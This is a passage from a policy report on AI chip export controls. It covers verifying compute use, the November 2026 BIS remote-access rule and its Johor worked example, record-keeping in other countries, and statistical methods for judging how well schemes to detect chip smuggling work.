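No single provider can tell how many chips each of the others rented out. Two of them could work out the third's figure by sharing what they know, so the method protects these figures better when many providers take part.

However, a divided arrangement makes mistakes harder to find. If one provider traces a tenant to the wrong parent, its chips go into the wrong total, and nobody else sees enough to correct it. A central keeper might notice that two providers list different parents for the same tenant. Without one, auditors would have to check a sample of each provider's ownership research. Avellar also thinks compute audits would need some platform for sharing information between providers, and points to the one US financial institutions use to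 detect fraud.

A mixture seems most practical for export controls. Providers could keep their customers' names and report coded monthly totals, manufacturers could supply the list of chips, and BIS could receive the details only when the two didn't match. This would require more software than a single database, but operators outside the United States would have less reason to refuse.

### Verifying an international agreement

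Rival governments would probably not accept a single keeper chosen by one of them, so proposals for international agreements rely heavily on checking information without revealing it. Baker and colleagues worked out such a system in a working paper for RAND, a research organisation, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Companies with that much compute would declare the clusters they own and what they do with them. A verifier would then check that:

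- nobody has left a large cluster out of the declarations;
- the declared clusters have done no large amount of undeclared work;
- the declared work happened as described;
- the work complied with the agreement.

An agreement that only limits how much compute each country owns would need just the check for missing clusters, so how the chips are used could stay private. An agreement on what developers may train would also need some check on how the chips are used.

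The check for undeclared work resembles the capacity check above, but it goes a step further. A bill shows that a tenant rented a million chip-hours without showing that the declared training run needed so many. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how many hours an efficient run would have taken:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}.$$

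Suppose a developer declares a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on H100s. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so the run would take about 694,000 chip-hours. If the developer used a million, the verifier would need to ask about the other 306,000. The developer might have hidden a second project in those hours, or its software might be inefficient. At 28% utilisation, the declared run would take about a million chip-hours.

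Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. To reduce such false alarms, they suggest basing the calculation on the efficiency that developers achieve in practice, and helping an inefficient developer improve its software, perhaps with compensation. The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from electricity use, or compare the pattern of power use over time with what the declared job should produce. Both methods need more research, since power use depends on things such as the type of calculation and the temperature. Some chips also do work unrelated to AI. The verifier can recognise some of this work from the code or the movement of data, and can question implausible claims, such as an AI company's claim that it used a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations.

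To check what a developer trained, the verifier has to test secret models, data and code without taking a copy. Baker and colleagues describe two ways. With confidential computing, the developer and the verifier both inspect a test program in advance, then encrypt their data so that only this program, on particular hardware, can read it. The program might return only "pass" or "fail", which is far too little information to leak a model. The second way is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the machines, while the developer controls the surrounding room and limits what leaves it.

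Neither method is ready for use between hostile states. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD. They therefore propose combining six fairly independent approaches: security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The approaches based on people could start soonest. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and any of them might have reported a serious violation. But a government planning to cheat could choose a small, loyal team.

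An export-control scheme needs much less than this, because it has to establish how many chip-hours each parent company used and doesn't need to test anyone's model. The most useful parts of the proposals for such a scheme are their methods for metering chips, responding to ambiguous results and dividing information between parties that don't trust each other.

### Protecting the joined data

Joining the records creates information that neither contains alone. Baker and colleagues consider a list of who owns which clusters less sensitive than details of their use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The joined record's sensitivity is somewhere between the two. It contains no models or training data, but it would show that a developer had rented 50,000 chips since May. A competitor could guess from this that a large training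 run had begun. An attacker who stole the record would also learn which buildings to break into or sabotage.

The keeper could misuse the data too. A manufacturer might approach an operator's best tenants and offer to sell them chips directly. A government might use a small mismatch as an excuse to delay shipments to a company it disliked. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and would limit it to large-scale compute. The risk is greater if the same system can switch chips off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one such device, a FlexHEG, which inspectors could attach to existing chips. It would check that a chip followed agreed rules without exposing private data, and it could disable the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action of this kind.

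The same principle can protect names. The keeper could encrypt them and give half the key to a second body, such as a court or an independent auditor, so that nobody could identify a tenant without a documented mismatch. A log of every search would make casual snooping riskier. For international inspections, Baker and colleagues borrow a practice from nuclear safeguards. Inspectors read the measuring devices on site while the owner watches, so the devices don't have to send data over the internet.

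Deleting data is the surest protection against theft, but it also destroys evidence. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive data, such as users' prompts, encrypted and in the owner's own country, perhaps for only a few days if nobody finds a discrepancy. A few days would be much too short for allocation logs. In the Supermicro case, the court unsealed the indictment ten months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025. A keeper could store monthly totals for several years and let operators delete their hourly logs after, say, 18 months, unless an investigation was open. Once the logs were deleted, an investigator could still find out how many hours a company had used, but not on which chips.

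## How far do present rules join identity checks and hardware tracking?

No country is known to have a scheme that connects individual chips to the tenants who use them. The closest law is a US rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which BIS filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later. It now requires companies that supply AI chips to find out whom a foreign data centre serves, but not which chips each customer uses.

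BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS may revise it afterwards.

### The remote-access licence

A supplier needs a licence to send AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A restricted company is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Katten lists 24 countries in that group, including China, Russia and Iran. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding a definite answer.

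National Law Review puts the H100's TPP at 15,832, slightly below the round figure of 16,000. At that value, 758 H100s exceed the threshold. So do 334 of the newer B200s, or five racks of 72 B200s. Only the compute that restricted companies can use counts, so a site with 100,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold, while a site with 1,000 would exceed it by renting 800 to one.

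The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer over several connected buildings, even if the link is only digital. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must add together the compute of separate restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each might count as 800 chips or as two lots of 400.

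The restricted company may also be the tenant's customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that the rule's preamble covers a tenant from an unrestricted country that trains, helps to train or merely provides AI models for a restricted company. Suppose a Singapore firm rents 1,000 H100s in Jakarta and sells a Chinese bank access to a finished model. The data centre's chip supplier might still need a licence, even though the tenant is Singaporean. It is unclear how much of the firm's compute would count, since the bank may use only a small part of it.

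The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold a year after buying its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever holds the chips must get a licence for it, even if they bought them second-hand. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the duty. US export rules normally ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't rely on this allowance when they know of a prohibited use.

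### What suppliers have to ask

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's identity checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says this seems to widen the concept of an ultimate parent, because a company can control another without owning most of it. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

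If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier has a red flag. BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless it resolves the red flag before the sale. In a long chain of resellers, this gives the supplier a reason to look beyond its direct customer. When Aivres sold 2,300 Blackwell chips to Indosat, it could treat Indosat as the customer and ask nothing further. Under the new rule, it would have had to ask whom Indosat planned to serve, which Indosat knew was INF Tech in Shanghai.

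The new duty should work better against companies that previously preferred not to ask than against deliberate fraud. The supplier relies on the information the data centre gives it, and the rule doesn't require an independent auditor to confirm the tenants. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 in the Supermicro case produced false leases with help from inside the seller, and people willing to do that could presumably produce a false customer list.

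According to Jones Day, when a shipment doesn't need a licence, the supplier must also warn the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use would require one, and that the recipient would be responsible for getting it. An operator that has received this notice can hardly claim it thought its duties ended at delivery.

Katten advise data centre operators to go further and track the compute they allocate to each group of related customers across all linked sites. They also recommend contracts that ban restricted use and resale and let the operator audit customers and suspend or terminate their service. If operators follow this advice, many will hold much of the information a joined scheme needs, but it will stay in their own files unless a supplier or BIS asks for it.

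### Services that already exist

Data centres that already served restricted companies before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the operator must hold the licence by then, and a pending application isn't enough. An operator that misses the deadline may face future export restrictions.

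The wording leaves some doubt about who has to apply for a licence. The 90-day provision covers data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, but doesn't define the phrase. WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold, but note that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. This matters to an operator that installed its chips years ago, has kept the same tenants and isn't transferring anything.

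The rule makes an exception for compute used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it has made. A system that generates text, images, software or other new content doesn't qualify.

This exclusion depends on what the tenant does with the chips, which neither an identity record nor a hardware record can show with certainty. A company could rent 1,000 H100s to recommend videos and use them at night to train a chatbot. Katten also found that the rule contradicts itself, because its text exempts recommender systems but its preamble requires operators that serve them to have a licence after 90 days. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

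### Five countries and a monthly report

A company needs the second new licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. It decides each application individually, considering how well the country's export controls work and whether its authorities cooperate with BIS. Holland & Knight also report a new licence for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between preapproved entities, but other law firms name only the five countries.

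The licence covers transfers within a country, so a Malaysian distributor that obeys the rule can't sell chips to another Malaysian company without BIS learning of it. This puts a government check on the stage of the supply chain where much of the shell company activity takes place.

Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence. Instead, the supplier reports each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the fields, which answer several of the questions a chip registry would ask:

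| Field in the monthly report | What a registry could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents | Who sold the chips, who received them and who is behind each company |
| Ultimate destination and any additional end users | Where the chips should go and who else should use them |
| Export control category, product name and stock code | The model |
| TPP and quantity | The total computing power |
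| Date of the transaction | When the chips changed hands |

The report is one of the few records that already include both the ultimate parent and the chip model. BIS could use it to add up everything one American company has received in the five countries. If 20 subsidiaries each received 500 H100s, for example, the total would be about 158 million TPP.

But the list of fields doesn't include a serial number, and thousands of identical chips share the same stock code. If police in Shenzhen found 100 H100s, they couldn't match them to a monthly report, although the server maker's sales records might help. The report also covers a sale rather than an installation, so nobody has to file another one when a server fails, moves to a different building in the same company, or is used by a new tenant.

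### A Malaysian data centre with 2,000 H100s

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H100s in January 2027 for a data centre in Johor. It plans to rent 800 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company and the other 1,200 to local firms.

The shipment needs a licence because it is going to Malaysia and the buyer isn't American. The supplier also has to ask about the data centre's customers. If the operator has done its checks properly, it names the Singapore subsidiary and its Chinese parent. The compute for that customer comes to

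$$800 \times 15{,}832 = 12{,}665{,}600 \text{ TPP},$$

about 5.5% above the threshold. The planned rental therefore triggers the remote-access licence too, and no general licence exception applies.

BIS would decide that application case by case. If the Shenzhen company tried to buy the same 800 chips, BIS would usually start from a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS eased its review of chips going to China and Macau if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (BIS, 2026). The H200 is within both limits. The easier review has conditions, including that the recipient must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

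Now suppose the operator at first has only local customers and signs the Singapore subsidiary in June. The supplier's original answer to BIS was true and no chip has moved, but the operator still needs a licence before the new tenant starts, and the supplier may not hear about it. If the rental had already been running when the rule was published, the operator would need a licence by 17 February 2027.

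Small changes to the example can have large effects:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The subsidiary rents 757 chips | 11,984,824 TPP, so no remote-access licence |
| It rents 400 in Johor and 400 at a linked site | The rule adds them together, so a licence |
| It rents 400 in Johor and 400 from an unconnected provider | Each provider is at about 6.3 million, so apparently no licence |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 each in Johor | Unclear |
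| The chips only rank products for an online shop | No remote-access licence if the exclusion applies, but a report to BIS |
| The operator has an American parent | A monthly report replaces the licence to ship to Malaysia, but the remote-access licence still applies |

The third row is another example of the splitting problem. The rule doesn't require anyone to routinely compare the two providers' files, and BIS could request both only if it already had a reason to look.

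Even with every licence in place, the paperwork would not show which 800 of the 2,000 chips the subsidiary uses. This matters even if the chips are identical, because the operator could secretly sell 300 of them and invent local tenants for the missing machines, and no official document would contain a chip number to check. Or it could give the subsidiary 1,100 chips and report 800. To detect either, BIS would need the allocation log and a list of the chips actually on site. Nvidia's planned Fleet Intelligence requirement could supply such a list for some operators, and the Chip Security Act could require location checks, but neither would connect a chip to a tenant.

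### Does BIS have authority over remote access?

Cloud companies had good reason to think that renting out compute didn't need an export licence. BIS advised in January 2009 that it didn't and reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Congress has not amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, to cover remote access explicitly.

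BIS's best argument is that the new rule formally controls chips. Export law has long allowed the agency to ask what a buyer will do with an item and to refuse a licence for some uses. Shipping 2,000 H100s to Johor is an ordinary export, and BIS can plausibly treat the Chinese tenant as part of the intended use. The argument is weaker when the chips are already in Johor and the operator only signs a new customer. BIS calls that an "in-country transfer" because the use has changed, but the chips stay in the same rack with the same holder. The operator is providing the new customer with a service, which BIS used to say it didn't control.

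The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit authority. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. That makes it awkward for the agency to argue that it had the power all along, though a court could decide that the bill would only have clarified existing law. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

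BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The outside drafting isn't unlawful, but it may matter if BIS has to defend and enforce the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

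There is also a dispute about which past exports needed a licence. Since 2023, companies have needed one to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now says this always included chips in a third country if such an entity bought them, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data centre's compute. It advises companies that broke the requirement to disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments significant but contestable, and National Law Review treats BIS's reading as retroactive.

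In the Johor example, the Chinese tenant uses 40% of the compute, so it would not be the main user under this older control. It would be if it used 1,001 of the 2,000 chips. BIS's reading could also raise questions about the arrangement between Indosat and INF Tech, which lawyers told *The Wall Street Journal* was legal at the time. The answer would depend on details such as INF Tech's share of the data centre's compute. INF Tech says it follows the export rules.

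The retroactive claim looks like the weakest part of BIS's position, because companies could point to years of official advice that providing computing capacity wasn't an export. A company that sold chips to such a data centre still has to decide whether to report itself, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first. No court appears to have ruled on any of these questions by early December 2026. If a court struck down the remote-access licence, the licence for the five countries would probably survive, since it concerns the chips' destination and doesn't depend on a new theory of what an export is.

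### What replaced the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed most of an earlier, much broader system, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country.

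Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited chips. China and other embargoed countries would normally get none. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, which it could raise by making security commitments to the US government. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

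Large data centre companies could apply for a general authorisation instead of a licence for each shipment. According to Mondaq, companies with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and authorised companies had to report to BIS. These reports would have shown BIS fairly well where the largest companies held their chips.

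The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. For the next 18 months, companies were unsure which of the older controls still applied. BIS resolved part of this uncertainty on 31 May 2026 by confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

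The present system has no country allocations, and the repeal removed the special authorisations for data centres and a control on files containing trained AI models. The remote-access licence, the five-country licence and tighter checks on chip designers have replaced them. If an unapproved designer or its ultimate parent is in certain countries, including the five, foundries and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that the designer's chip is harmless. Holland & Knight expect designers in Israel to face immediate disruption because they can't use the temporary "authorized" status and need full approval.

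The rules thus now focus more on who uses the chips than on how many a country has. A European data centre can buy any number of H100s without a remote-access licence if its customers aren't restricted. For a Chinese tenant, the new threshold is less than half the amount that an ordinary buyer could have received in a year under the low-volume exception. This is a better use of identity checks, but BIS has given up the regular reports on data centres that the authorisations would have produced. The monthly reports replace them only for shipments to American companies in five countries.

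### Malaysia and other countries

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, tranship or send American AI chips through the country, and companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Companies don't need this permit to import chips and keep them in Malaysia, which helps explain why the trade minister told Parliament in December 2026 that his government didn't know who was importing them.

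The planned disclosure law would fill part of this gap. Vanguard USA reports that data centres would have to disclose both their power use and their GPU imports, so officials could compare the two. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 2,000 busy H100s need about 2.6 megawatts before cooling. If the Johor operator declared 2,000 chips but its servers never drew more than one megawatt, an official could ask whether the chips were idle, still in boxes or no longer there. The law would be more useful if it also required data centres to name their large tenants.

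Malaysia also has its own reasons to act, because the US Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule and could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

Singapore controls exports of strategic goods, and its authorities can prosecute false statements about a server's final user, as the cases there show. It does not appear to have a public chip registry or a general rule requiring data centres to trace every large tenant's ultimate parent. The new American licence therefore adds a good deal to what Singapore's own law requires.

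The European Union collects related information for other purposes. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Separate energy rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. The Commission may therefore know that a developer has trained a large model and that a particular site uses a lot of electricity, but neither set of rules requires a list of chips or tenants.

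China has the broadest identity check of these countries. Its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud providers to verify their customers' real identities, however little compute the customers rent. The law was not designed to trace the customers' AI chips. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Johor deals with a Malaysian operator, so Chinese cloud providers' checks wouldn't normally record the rental.

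### Data centres inside the United States

The remote-access rule applies to exports and to later transfers in foreign countries. As National Law Review explains, a chip installed in a US data centre has never left the country, so the rule's text doesn't cover compute rented from it. If the Shenzhen company's subsidiary rented its 800 H100s in Texas instead of Johor, the American operator would not need this licence, even if the subsidiary rented 8,000.

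Other US laws still apply, including sanctions and restrictions on helping foreign weapons programmes. American authorities can also demand records from a provider in Texas much more easily than from one in Malaysia. There is a reasonable case for treating domestic data centres more lightly, since the government can inspect them and a provider can cut a customer off the same day officials object.

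But the authorities first have to learn that the customer exists. The January 2024 cloud proposal would have helped them do that, but it never took effect. So a provider in Johor now has to trace a large tenant to Shenzhen before its supplier can safely sell the provider more chips, while a provider in Texas has no equivalent duty under the remote-access rule.

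## How can one tell whether a layered scheme works?

Even if a government fully linked its identity and hardware records, it might still not know whether fewer restricted companies were getting compute. Enforcement figures are a poor guide to this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, and about $324 million in penalties, up from $16 million. But indictments rise both when investigators improve and when smuggling increases. Penalty totals depend heavily on single cases. Cadence Design Systems accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025, and its case concerned exports of chip design tools, not diverted AI chips.

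### What to measure

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of the relevant compute whose user and location someone has actually checked |
| Chance of detection | The share of real violations that the checks find |
| Time to detection | The time between a violation and the moment someone who can act learns of it |
| False alarms | The number of honest customers or sites that the checks flag |
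| Cost | Money and staff time, including the time spent on false alarms |
| Displacement | Violations that move to places the scheme doesn't cover |

A layered scheme can find violations only in the compute it covers. If it covers 70% of the relevant compute and its checks find 80% of the violations there, it finds 56% of all violations, assuming that violators spread themselves evenly across all the compute. The actual share is probably lower, because violators have an obvious reason to use the uncovered 30%.

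A scheme may also expose a smuggler only after many chips have got through. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of catching any one shipment. A smuggler who sends ten has an 89% chance of losing at least one, and an investigation may then uncover the rest. But if the smuggler keeps going until the first catch, four shipments get through on average. An evaluator should report both how many smugglers the scheme exposes and how many chips it stops.

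### Targets from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors decide in advance how large a loss they must be able to find and how quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this amount a "significant quantity", which is roughly how much material someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive from. It bases the deadline on the "conversion time", the estimated time needed to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

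| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

To meet the inspection goal for a nuclear site, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity of nuclear material over each accounting period, even a little at a time. They must also check often enough during the year to notice if someone takes that much at once. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes guidance that allows longer detection times for countries where the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

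For chips, the natural significant quantity under current US rules is 12 million TPP, or 750 H100s. Inspectors would need to add up losses over time, because a company that removed one eight-chip server a week would exceed that amount in less than two years.

The deadline is harder to choose. A chip needs no conversion, so a smuggler can use it as soon as it has power, cooling and a network, but the harm from a stolen chip builds up gradually. Running for 30 days at 40% of full speed, 750 H100s perform about 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than 1% of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in Executive Order 14110. A hidden tenant of that size would gain fairly little before a monthly check, and the operator could then cut it off. A tenant with 10,200 H100s would reach about a tenth of the threshold in the same month. Larger losses therefore need a shorter deadline, as do physical shipments,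 since nobody can cut off a chip that has already reached another country.

The IAEA commonly plans its sampling for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection. If monthly checks each have an independent 50% chance of finding a continuing violation, the chance of finding it within three checks is 87.5%, compared with 49% if each check has a 20% chance. A chip scheme might aim to detect 90% of losses of 750 H100s or more within 30 days. Such a target is somewhat arbitrary, but it lets an evaluator determine whether the scheme has failed.

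### What a second layer adds

Suppose an identity check catches 60% of evaders and a hardware check catches 50%. If the checks are independent, an evader escapes both with a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, so together they catch

$$1 - (0.4 \times 0.5) = 80\%.$$

If everyone who escapes the identity check also escapes the hardware check, the two together catch only 60% of evaders, and the government has paid for a second check that catches no one new. The combined figure could also reach 100% if the hardware check caught every evader the identity check missed.

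An evaluator needs to know how well the hardware check works on evaders who have already passed the identity check. If the identity check catches 60% of all evaders and the hardware check catches 50%, multiplying their failure rates suggests that together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. But if the hardware check catches only 20% of the evaders who pass the identity check, the scheme catches 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%, so the first estimate is 12 percentage points too high.

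The checks are likely to overlap somewhat in the evasions they miss. If a registry copies the holder's name from the seller's customer file, a false name passes both checks. A corrupt manager may approve the customer and also choose the auditor, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. A smuggler who can afford a convincing front company can probably also afford convincing dummy servers. A timed signature from the chip overlaps less with an identity check, because a smuggler can't produce one with false papers.

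Past cases will tend to overstate the gain from layering checks, because evaders adapt. If one method beats both checks, smugglers will move to it, and the checks may catch few of next year's evaders even if they would have caught 80% of last year's.

### How many servers to inspect

Take a company with 5,000 eight-chip H100 servers. If 100 servers are missing, it has lost 800 chips, or 12.8 million TPP, which is just above the significant quantity. That is 2% of the fleet. An inspector who picks *n* servers at random from the company's list finds at least one missing with a probability of about

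$$1 - 0.98^n.$$

If 2% of the servers are missing, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If all 149 are present, the inspector can conclude that a loss of 2% or more would probably have shown up, but not that nothing is missing.

The calculation assumes that the inspector always recognises a missing server. The IAEA distinguishes the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it as defective, and needs both to work out the chance of detection. If dummies have replaced the missing servers and the inspector recognises a dummy only half the time, each check has a 1% chance of exposing one instead of 2%. The inspector then needs

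$$1 - 0.99^n \geq 0.95,$$

which takes 299 servers. If the inspector never recognises a dummy, no number is enough. An inspector who only reads labels is in that position when the dummies carry the real servers' serial numbers. Switching on 149 servers would be far more useful than scanning 5,000.

Smugglers can also interfere with inspections. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes charges that one defendant helped organise sham inspections to mislead US authorities about where Nvidia chips had gone. If the suspect chooses the building or the boxes, the sample isn't random and the formula doesn't apply.

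A fixed sample works less well for a larger fleet. If the company has 50,000 servers, the same 100 missing ones are 0.2% of the total, and a 95% chance of finding one takes 1,497 checks. A rule to "check 149 servers" would let the biggest companies lose the most servers before inspectors were likely to notice. Inspectors should instead decide how many missing servers they want to be able to detect, then calculate the sample size from that number.

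An operator might also borrow servers from another site for the day of the visit. Nuclear inspectors guard against similar borrowing by visiting two sites at once, or by making random visits at short notice. For some of these random visits, the plant regularly files its operating data in a "mailbox" without knowing whether anyone will come to check. A data centre could do the same with the serial number and position of every server. A cheating operator would then have to file a false list before knowing which machines the inspector wanted to see.

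Some violations leave only temporary evidence. If a hidden tenant uses a site for six days in a 30-day month, one visit on a random day has a 20% chance of falling on one of those days. If the inspector recognises the problem half the time, the chance of detection drops to 10%. Visits are a poor way to find short-term tenants, which is one reason to keep allocation logs and meter readings.

### False alarms

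Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose providers have 5,000 large customers, 10 of whom are evaders, and a test catches 80% of evaders but wrongly flags 2% of honest customers. The test finds 8 evaders and flags about 100 honest customers, so only about one alarm in 13 is real.

A second, independent test of the same quality can reduce the false alarms or find more evaders, depending on how investigators combine the results:

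| Investigate when | Evaders found | Honest customers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test is in use and flags the customer | 8 | 100 |
| Two tests are in use and both flag the customer | 6.4 | 2 |
| Two tests are in use and either flags the customer | 9.6 | 198 |

If both checks have to flag a customer, roughly three alarms in four are real, but nearly four of the ten evaders are missed. The improvement from 60% to 80% in the earlier example comes from acting on an alarm from either check, which also produces more false alarms. A scheme's promoters therefore can't claim both the detection rate of the "either" rule and the false-alarm rate of the "both" rule.

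False alarms can also overlap. A young company with foreign investors and a sudden need for 1,000 GPUs may look suspicious in both its ownership and hardware records. If half of the honest customers who fail one test also fail the other, the "both" rule leaves about 50 false alarms instead of 2.

The choice affects cost. As an illustration, if a full investigation cost $5,000 and the second test cost $500 per flagged customer, investigating all 108 customers flagged by one test would cost about $540,000, or $67,000 for each evader found. Running the second test on those 108 customers and investigating only those who fail again would cost about $96,000, or $15,000 per evader. The second approach is better value unless the one or two extra evaders it misses are the largest. A sensible compromise would be to immediately investigate customers that fail both tests and request documents from the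 other flagged customers.

The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm probability at about 1% when it tests whether nuclear material is missing. At that rate, each test of the 4,990 honest customers would still produce about 50 false alarms. Monthly tests could produce about 600 a year, although many might concern the same customers.

### How many chips do smugglers move now?

An evaluator needs a baseline to find out whether a scheme reduces smuggling. The most detailed is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI. It measures smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

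| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

CNAS (2025) relied partly on Chinese shopping sites, where researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips. When sellers stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for a server listing and 400 for a card listing, which implied around 100,000 H100s in all. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

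Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first adds up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells, adds chips that bypass the sellers, and gives 700,000. Their rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but the three organisations' estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch's seller calculation borrows several assumptions from CNAS.

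Two cases account for most of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of alleged diversions, with about 141,000 attributed to Supermicro and 111,000 to Megaspeed. Epoch assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, while prosecutors give a specific figure only for $510 million worth. The Megaspeed figure comes from the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's first inventory. Nvidia later said it had found hardware in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies diverting any. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026), Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted the chips. Epoch allows for the possibility that few or none of these chips reached China.

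The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's median guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The report gives the 90% range as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total smuggled would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 60% and 1.5 million at a rate of 10%.

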